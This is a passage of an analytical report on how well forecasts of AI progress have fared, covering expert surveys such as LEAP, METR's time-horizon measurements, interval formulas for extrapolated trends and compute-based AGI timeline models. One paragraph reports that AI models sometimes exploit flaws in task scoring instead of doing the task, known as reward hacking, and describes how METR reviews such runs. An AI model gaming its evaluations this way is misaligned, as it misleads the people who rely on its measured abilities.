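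Respondents did worse on four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risks. They gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% to the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but three questions are too few for the score to mean much. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no outcome because OpenAI dropped the category. The biological forecast was wrong because respondents did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training, though they correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of threat.

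### What the respondents' short timelines mean for the results

Half of the AI Digest respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 put the 50% date at 2042. The AI Digest group was also fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less.

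People who expect fast progress will tend to look accurate in a year when progress is fast. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 gave lower forecasts for FrontierMath, so a more sceptical sample would probably have had a lower median. The good benchmark medians therefore show that a sample expecting fast progress forecast 2025 well, but not that AI researchers in general would have done so, or that the same people would do well in a slow year.

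The benchmark results also provide little support for the respondents' HLMI dates. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored an average of −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with 0.059 for everyone else. Higher scores are better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Two people can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about HLMI if only one of them thinks benchmarks measure progress towards it.

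### How LEAP works

LEAP began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spends 90. The Forecasting Research Institute pays all participants and adds prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules.

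The experts who joined LEAP differ somewhat from those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked for leading AI companies, compared with 18% of those invited. The organisers give more weight to underrepresented groups, which barely changes the main results. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences, but LEAP has far more information about its experts than an open survey like AI Digest's has about its respondents.

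For most quantities, panellists give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The first and last form a 50% interval. If panellists are calibrated, half of all outcomes should fall outside these intervals, so a miss is much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it would be for AI Digest's 80% intervals.

The organisers fit a curve to each panellist's three quantiles and average the curves. They then split the variance of the combined curve into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. The experts' median forecast is that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, and the middle half of the combined curve runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. About 53% of the variance comes from individual uncertainty and 47% from disagreement.

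The raw answers show a similar pattern without any fitted curves. The middle half of the experts gave medians between 9% and 30%, while the typical expert's own 50% interval ran from 9% to 28%. The spread between experts was therefore about as wide as the typical expert's own uncertainty. The organisers warn that the combined curve may not be the most accurate forecast, because averaging the curves of well-calibrated people produces a miscalibrated curve, usually one that is too wide.

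### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes so far

Several of LEAP's forecasts already look too low, although none of the deadlines in this table has passed.

| Question | Median forecasts | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath record by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) record in 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% or 53%, depending on the source |
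| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion in July 2026 |

The clearest underestimate is on FrontierMath. In mid-2025, when the record was 19%, the median expert on the panel expected it to reach 75% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, the record was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. It therefore passed the median expert's forecast more than four years early, and at least three-quarters of the experts had given a median forecast for 2030 below 94%.

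AI Digest's respondents, who answered at least five months before LEAP's panellists, forecast 40% on the same benchmark for the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and he describes himself as more bullish than most of the panel. LEAP's members expected slower progress than AI Digest's respondents, although they had more recent information and, on average, stronger credentials.

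LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the record score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on newer problems.

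Todd gives a higher record for LiveCodeBench Pro, 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't say which problems it refers to. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, which may explain why the figures vary so much. GPT-5.2's 33% would then mean five correct answers, and the experts' forecast of 14% about two. Todd's 53% would be eight out of 15, which suggests a set of the same size but doesn't identify the quarter. The forecast was too low on either figure, but each extra solution adds almost seven points, so this is a noisier measure of progress than FrontierMath.

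The forecasts for METR's time horizon were closer. When panellists answered in April and May 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That horizon was just above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and just below the medians of the other two groups, with more than seven months left.

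The experts' longer-range forecast is hard to reconcile with their short-range one. They expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies about one doubling every three years after 2026. At the earlier pace, the horizon would grow from 3.4 hours to eight in less than a year. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037.

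Some experts may have expected progress to stall, and others may have doubted that anyone would measure it. METR says it sometimes takes a while to test new models and skips some entirely, so the question could resolve well after AI reaches eight hours. That could explain a delay of months, but hardly one of several years.

A forecast can also miss because its starting value is later revised. Panellists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024, and by Todd's account most of them expected about 4% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so their forecast was too low. But the researchers who produced the 2% estimate had revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with that midpoint, use of AI grew by about 40%, less than the doubling panellists had expected.

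The early-resolution bias described earlier also affects forecasts of a record, so a list of LEAP's errors in 2026 will consist almost entirely of underestimates, though the FrontierMath forecast was wrong by any standard. For example, the median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and if that is too optimistic, nobody will be able to show it for several years.

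### LEAP's dates for AGI

In the eighth survey, LEAP's organisers asked panellists how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' median year for this, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

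Someone who gave the median answer to every question would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, because half of the 80% falls before that date. The chance would be 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. It would reach 50% around 2057, though 2050 is easily misread as the year when it does.

Even the conditional year is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042 for HLMI, although LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. The later year may reflect who is on the panel, or the extra requirement that most of the panel agree. The question at least asks for a probability, unlike the scenario question that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised for asking about a share of votes.

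LEAP did not repeat any of its first questions until the eighth survey, when it repeated one about AI's overall impact rather than the date of AGI. For that question, panellists predict where AI will be in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

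| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The averages include only people who answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. The rise was small. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and almost caught up with them. On average, panellists came to expect more from AI by 2040, but the results don't show whether they now expect AGI sooner, or by how many years.

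### Todd's scorecard

Most of LEAP's published comparisons are between outcomes and median forecasts. Calibrated forecasters should see half of all outcomes above their medians, but to tell whether panellists were overconfident, we need to know how many outcomes fell outside their intervals. As of October 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP. Its report on the ninth survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), presents new forecasts about harm from AI, some for 2050.

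Todd has published a check of his own forecasts, including five quantities he predicted for LEAP.

| Quantity | Todd's forecast | Latest value | Todd's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% in September 2026 | Much too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Much too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours (about 5 to 9) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 | On track |
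| Work tasks assisted by AI | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Within his interval so far |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $100 billion in July 2026, for OpenAI and Anthropic | Perhaps too high, but within his interval |

By Todd's count, three of the five are within his intervals. If these are the 50% intervals that LEAP asks for, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three, so the count doesn't suggest overconfidence. The size and direction of the two misses are more worrying. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution 15 months before that date, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed it.

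Todd gives two reasons for his underestimates. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or the older, slower trend would return, so he often forecast something halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He had also been thinking of benchmark gains in percentage points, even though at low scores a rise from 10% to 20% is the same kind of step as one from 2% to 4%.

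A forecaster who can't tell which of two trends will hold can reasonably put the median halfway between them, but needs an interval that covers both. In the earlier example, a time horizon of 110 minutes would grow in two years to about 20 hours on the slower trend and 117 hours on the faster one. The halfway point, measured in doublings, is about 48 hours. If either trend holds, that forecast will be off by a factor of about 2.4, and an interval of 30 to 75 hours would miss the result.

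In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who now works at METR reviews their 14 January predictions for 2026. About a month later, those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

Todd concludes more broadly that almost everyone underestimated AI and that superforecasters did so most. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is well supported for benchmarks and revenue, but less so for AI's wider effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The claim about superforecasters doesn't fit well with LEAP's eighth survey, in which they expected longer time horizons and earlier AGI than the experts did.

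Todd also says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since. It is too early to tell whether he is right. LEAP collected the LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025, so one of his two big misses dates from the end of that year. His time horizon forecast is more recent, but it won't resolve until the end of 2026.

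## Intervals from extrapolated trends

Individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule gives a central forecast but no interval. To add one, a forecaster has to estimate how far the outcome could land from the trend line. The fitted slope may be wrong because it comes from a short record, and even if it is right, new results will scatter around the line. Progress may also stop following the kind of curve the forecaster fitted. A formula can account for scatter and for error in the slope, but choosing the curve takes judgement.

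### Slope and scatter

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive such a formula for technologies whose costs fall exponentially. Write y_t for the logarithm of the cost in year t. Their model is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n_t is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent, because next year's change starts from this year's level. In an ordinary regression on time, a shock in one year has no effect on the next, so errors don't build up. Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk partly because it forecast better, especially at short range.

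The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends the line from the latest value. After τ years, the forecast error is τ times the error in μ, plus the sum of τ new shocks. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, so the slope contributes K²τ²/m to the variance of the error. The new shocks contribute K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add up:

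variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With m = 8, the standard error is 2.4K four years ahead and 6.9K sixteen years ahead. Scatter accounts for two-thirds of the variance at four years but only one-third at sixteen, where the rest comes from uncertainty in the slope. The two contributions are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, most of the variance comes from the slope.

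As an invented example, suppose the time horizon of the best AI model follows this process from quarter to quarter, with K equal to half a doubling, and a forecaster has data on eight quarterly changes. One year ahead, the 80% interval extends 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three, on either side of the central forecast, so a forecast of 20 hours would have an interval from about 7 to 59 hours. Four years ahead, the interval extends a factor of about 22 on either side.

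The forecaster also has to estimate K. The expected squared error relative to the estimated K² is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.4 for eight changes and 2 for five. The errors then follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data up to then. They made 6,391 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. Each hindcast used the five most recent yearly changes.

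The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. If the formula gives only half the true variance, an 80% interval will contain only about 65% of outcomes. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess error to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. When they included 0.63 of the previous year's shock in each year's change, the model matched the observed errors well at nearly every horizon. However, they chose 0.63 to fit those errors, and direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. Some of the excess may therefore have another cause, such as changes in the underlying trends.

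Forecast errors fell as the window of past data grew from four yearly changes to sixteen, as expected if each technology improves at a fairly stable average rate. The data contained some structural breaks, but they weren't large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. There was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted more than 11 years ahead.

The selection of technologies makes these results somewhat better than a real forecaster would have achieved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over their whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

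Agreement between two extrapolation methods is weak evidence that either is accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) ran hindcasts with the time trend and with Wright's law, in which cost falls as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### How task results become a time horizon

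A cost is a number that somebody can look up, whereas METR's time horizon is itself an estimate. In a research note from March 2026, METR (2026) describes how it gets from task results to a horizon. The suite has about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits this curve to the model's success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

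A model's 50% horizon, h, is the task length, measured by the time people take, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. The fit gives less weight to tasks from large families, since they partly repeat each other.

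METR's confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. One draw may include a hard family three times and leave out another. The spread of the results over many draws shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks were in the suite. According to METR, this spread is often a factor of two in both directions. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

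The bootstrap leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The fitted curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten it and raise the 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

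The interval also omits noise in the task lengths. METR estimates that one person's time is within a factor of three of a task's true length in 80% of cases, and that a researcher's guess is within a factor of four. In the January suite, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though for leading models METR can't rule out no change or a reduction of up to 60%.

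More important for extrapolation, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. They reanalysed METR's data with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, and their estimates predicted held-out results better under a set of proper scoring rules. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

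The leading models crossed this flat stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 60 minutes. A trend fitted to those years includes several doublings that were unusually easy. Nguyen and Fithian's result weakens the case for expecting later doublings to take the same amount of time, though they don't dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially.

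### The fitting window

METR's January update gives doubling times for three windows. The table's last column extends each trend one year from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, to late November 2026.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

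METR's confidence interval for the doubling time in the window since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. Those limits correspond to horizons of 57 and 26 hours, and the forecasts from the other two windows both fall outside that range. The choice of window matters more here than the uncertainty within a window, but a confidence interval for the slope covers only the uncertainty within a window.

The hindcasts support using as much data as possible when the underlying rate is stable. If the rate changed in 2024, the older data mostly bias the forecast towards the earlier pace. Using only data since 2024 avoids this bias, but those data cover few models, and METR gives no interval for the resulting doubling time.

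Some published bands omit other kinds of uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks that take a working week or a working year, and produces its bands by resampling the AI models 10,000 times. It notes that these bands reflect variation between models but not uncertainty in the task sample. It also follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. Once the trend approaches that limit, the rule removes models above the line but keeps those below it, which makes progress look slower.

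### What later models showed

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The three trends, extended from 320 minutes, give a horizon of between 7 and 9.5 hours for that date. The measured horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, longer than all three extrapolations. But when METR used only tasks whose text and solutions are not public, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the gap only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

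METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, close to the end of the one-year extrapolation. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account of the update, which says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a working week. Astra came out about 40 weeks after Opus 4.5. For that date, the seven-month trend since 2019 gives 14.5 hours, the trend since 2023 gives 24, and the trend since 2024 gives 48. If a working week is 40 hours, the trend since 2024, the fastest of the three, was the closest, and the trend since 2019 was too low by a factor of almost three.

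This comparison is rough because the working-week figure is third-hand and has no stated success rate, and because METR had changed its tasks, so the starting value of 320 minutes isn't strictly comparable. Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which is between those of the two faster trends in the table.

The new tasks also include work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

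In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a related objection using OpenAI's internal data. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Fast growth on METR's tasks and slower growth on OpenAI's can both be real, but an interval fitted to one series has no known coverage for the other.

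### When the outcome itself changes

Checking a prediction interval normally requires a fixed outcome, but METR revises its published time horizons. The January 2026 update replaced part of the task suite, and METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. An interval of 100 to 200 minutes for GPT-5 would have contained the old estimate but not the new one.

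These revisions also made the trend steeper by lowering early values and raising recent ones, and the estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. With the older doubling time, the one-year forecast from 320 minutes would have been 54 hours instead of 92.

Another revision corrected a mistake in METR's fit. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included an unintended penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. According to METR, the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction.

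A saturated suite causes a different problem. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. None of the tasks in the January suite is longer than 30 hours, and METR's warning about values above 16 hours dates from May 2026, when it added Mythos Preview. Results from that suite could have refuted a forecast of 19 hours if models had stalled at 10, but they could not have distinguished 19 hours from 92. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

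A model's measured horizon also depends on how people judge cheating. AI models sometimes exploit a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. A handful of tasks moved Opus 4.6's horizon by almost five hours, so the decision on a few suspicious runs could plausibly move a horizon by as much.

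Forecasters can allow for these problems by naming the task suite and the edition of the results, and by widening their intervals. If METR's factor of two in each direction is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of the measurement error is about half a doubling. If that error is independent of the forecast error, it widens the quarterly forecaster's interval by only 8% a year ahead, but by almost 40% one quarter ahead, where forecasts are easiest to check.

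### Exponential or sigmoid

The choice between an exponential and a curve that levels off matters more the further ahead a forecast goes. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated that its inflection point, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025.

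A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on METR's older suite, so the ceiling must be about 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is weak evidence because both errors were calculated on the data used to fit the curves, and the sigmoid has three parameters while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also measured errors in minutes, although METR had fitted its trend to logarithms. A 20% error on Codex-Max's 173 minutes therefore adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors, while a 20% error on GPT-4 adds about 1. The sigmoid's typical error was only about 5 minutes, while METR's interval for GPT-5 alone ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so the sigmoid is partly fitted to noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge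 the limits of in-sample comparison and of comparing curves fitted in different ways.

Their second model explains how a series of plateaus could look exponential. It multiplies the capability of the base language model by a term for step-by-step reasoning, which AI companies have trained models to do since OpenAI's o1. Each part follows its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Under this model, exponential growth continues only if another breakthrough arrives as reasoning levels off, and past horizons can't be used to predict whether one will.

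Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Well before the first inflection point, all k factors grow together, and each factor stops contributing to the growth rate as it levels off. The simplified version therefore predicts slowing growth, whereas METR's series grew faster after 2024. The fitted model can match the speed-up because its two parts differ in steepness and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models.

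Later models allow a fairer test, which the single sigmoid quickly failed. Even the lower estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, 7 hours 11 minutes, is more than twice the curve's ceiling. The change of task suite explains only part of that gap, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by just 55%.

METR's exponential trend, which doubles every seven months, also gave forecasts that were too low. Starting from Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes, it gives under 4 hours for Opus 4.6, which was measured at 12 hours, and about 8 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which was measured at about a working week. The two-part model stays close to that exponential until about 3 July 2026 and falls below it afterwards, so its forecast for Astra was even lower.

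An exponential with a shorter doubling time fits the later models best, but that doesn't rule out a plateau. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. The later results confirm this fragility, although progress was faster than the seven-month trend, whereas they had suggested it might be slower.

### Whether advances keep to a schedule

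All of these curves represent progress as fairly smooth. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to study how evenly electronic components improve. For specifications such as memory speed, they tracked the frontier (roughly the best 1% of products) and counted a rise of at least 26% between observations as a substantial advance.

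In 29 closely examined capabilities, 78% of such advances lasted a single observed year. On average, the first observation supplied 79% of the total gain over the three years beginning with an advance. This pattern is partly due to the frontier's definition as a running record, which can only stay level or step up. Years with missing data can also make gradual progress look sudden.

Two models forecast which years would bring an advance in 204 capabilities. The simpler one used four facts about the frontier's history, and the other added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, such as competition between manufacturers. Both forecast each year from 2005 to 2023 using only earlier data.

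The extra indicators made the forecasts worse, raising the Brier score from 0.098 to 0.105. The richer model was also badly overconfident. When it gave probabilities between 30% and 40%, advances occurred only 10% of the time. Even the simple model did no better than a constant forecast of 10.9%, the overall frequency of advances, which would have scored 0.0975, although nobody knew that frequency beforehand.

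M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked for a pattern in the gaps between advances. They compared the real dates with advances shuffled across the whole period and found that the variation in gap length differed from what chance would produce. When they shuffled advances only within eight-year blocks, which allows for slow changes in the rate of progress, the difference no longer met their threshold for significance.

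Estimates of K from a short data series can miss the effect of rare jumps. If a substantial advance has an independent 10.9% chance of happening each year, there is about a 40% chance of seeing none in eight years. A random walk fitted to eight years without a jump will underestimate K, and the next jump may land far outside the interval. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of unusually large errors in their cost data, so the problem may be greater for records than for average costs. AI benchmark forecasts usually concern records, which can jump in a single day, as the MATH record did with Minerva.

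## Timeline models and the grading of their predictions

Extending a trend gives a future value of a measure, such as a time horizon of 40 hours, but no date for AGI. A timeline model is meant to provide that date. The modeller estimates how much of some input AGI requires and how fast that input is growing, then calculates when there will be enough of it.

### From a gap to a date

The usual input is effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Modellers count it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the simplest version:

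years until arrival = gap in orders of magnitude / orders of magnitude gained per year

Nobody knows either number, so the modeller gives each a probability distribution, then draws a random value from each and calculates the date. The modeller repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, and the resulting dates form the timeline forecast.

As an invented example, take a gap with a median of six orders of magnitude and an 80% interval from 3 to 12. Growth has a median of 0.6 a year, or about fourfold, with an 80% interval from 0.45 to 0.8. The gap is uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction and growth by a factor of 1.33. If both distributions are lognormal and independent, the squares of the logarithms add:

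(ln 2)² + (ln 1.33)² = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56

The square root of 0.56 is 0.75, which corresponds to a factor of 2.1. With a median arrival ten years away, the 80% interval therefore runs from about 4.7 to 21 years.

The gap accounts for 85% of the variance. Knowing its exact size would narrow the interval to 7.5–13.3 years, while knowing the exact growth rate would narrow it only to 5–20 years. People can measure growth every year, but they won't know the size of the gap until AGI arrives.

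More elaborate models include feedback from AI speeding up AI research. If growth tripled from 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude per year for the last two of the six orders of magnitude, arrival would take 4/0.6 + 2/1.8 = 7.8 years instead of ten. The strength of this feedback is also hard to estimate in advance.

### Biological Anchors and the missing algorithmic progress

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI. Cotra took a weighted average of five guesses, or anchors, such as one based on the computing capacity of the human brain. GPT-3, then the most advanced model, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Her median date for AGI was in the 2050s.

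Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the huge data centres of the following years. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve by 30% a year but has improved by about 200% a year.

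Differences in yearly growth compound. At 30% a year, efficiency rises 14-fold in a decade, and at 200% it rises 59,000-fold. Cotra's 30% rate would add 3.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute between 2020 and 2053, while the 200% rate would add as much in eight years. Her low growth rate is the main reason her median was so late, although the smaller errors also made it later.

Cotra's main evidence was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment explains about 30% of her error, and the rest came from the study's own estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured efficiency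 gains vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that many readers would want to change her figure. Estimating her uncertainty about that figure more carefully would have widened her interval, probably towards earlier dates. Newer estimates agree better with each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, with halving times between six and eight months.

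None of this tests the anchors themselves. Astral Codex Ten says they match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but that is an impression. The post also calls a date in the 2050s implausible because most current forecasts are earlier, and those forecasts haven't resolved either. The data do show that anyone who accepts Cotra's requirement should now expect AI to meet it much sooner than she calculated.

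### Davidson's model with new inputs

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added feedback loops to Cotra's framework. In the model, as AI automates more tasks, it attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. With its original settings, the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) replaced two of those settings. Epoch AI's data showed effective compute growing about 12-fold a year, where Davidson had assumed 2.5-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, the newer growth rate is 2.7 times as fast. The update also lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

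| Growth in effective compute | Operations required | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 10³⁶ | 2040 |
| 12-fold a year | 10³⁶ | Late 2034 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2 × 10³² | 2032 |
| 12-fold a year | 2 × 10³² | Late 2028 |

The update attributes about half of the change to the new growth rate. But the lower requirement moves the date further, whichever of the two is applied first, and it has much weaker support. It starts from a guess that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. The evidence for the guess includes interviews with researchers and a benchmark on which AI matched people who had worked for about four hours, but none of it measures a share of research tasks. The update then counts up from the effective compute of 2024 models, about 10²⁷, using Davidson's own estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude.

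The update, which allows for slower growth later, gives a central date of 2027–28, an aggressive date of 2026 and a conservative date of 2035. It doesn't assign probabilities to the three scenarios, so nobody can check their coverage. Some of their details can be compared with what happened in 2025. In the central scenario, AI companies' revenue would grow three- to tenfold that year, and revenue at the companies in the AI Digest survey grew 4.8-fold. In the aggressive scenario, AI would beat or saturate nearly all existing cognitive benchmarks, including FrontierMath, by around the end of 2025, but the FrontierMath record was then about 41%.

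### The curve behind AI 2027

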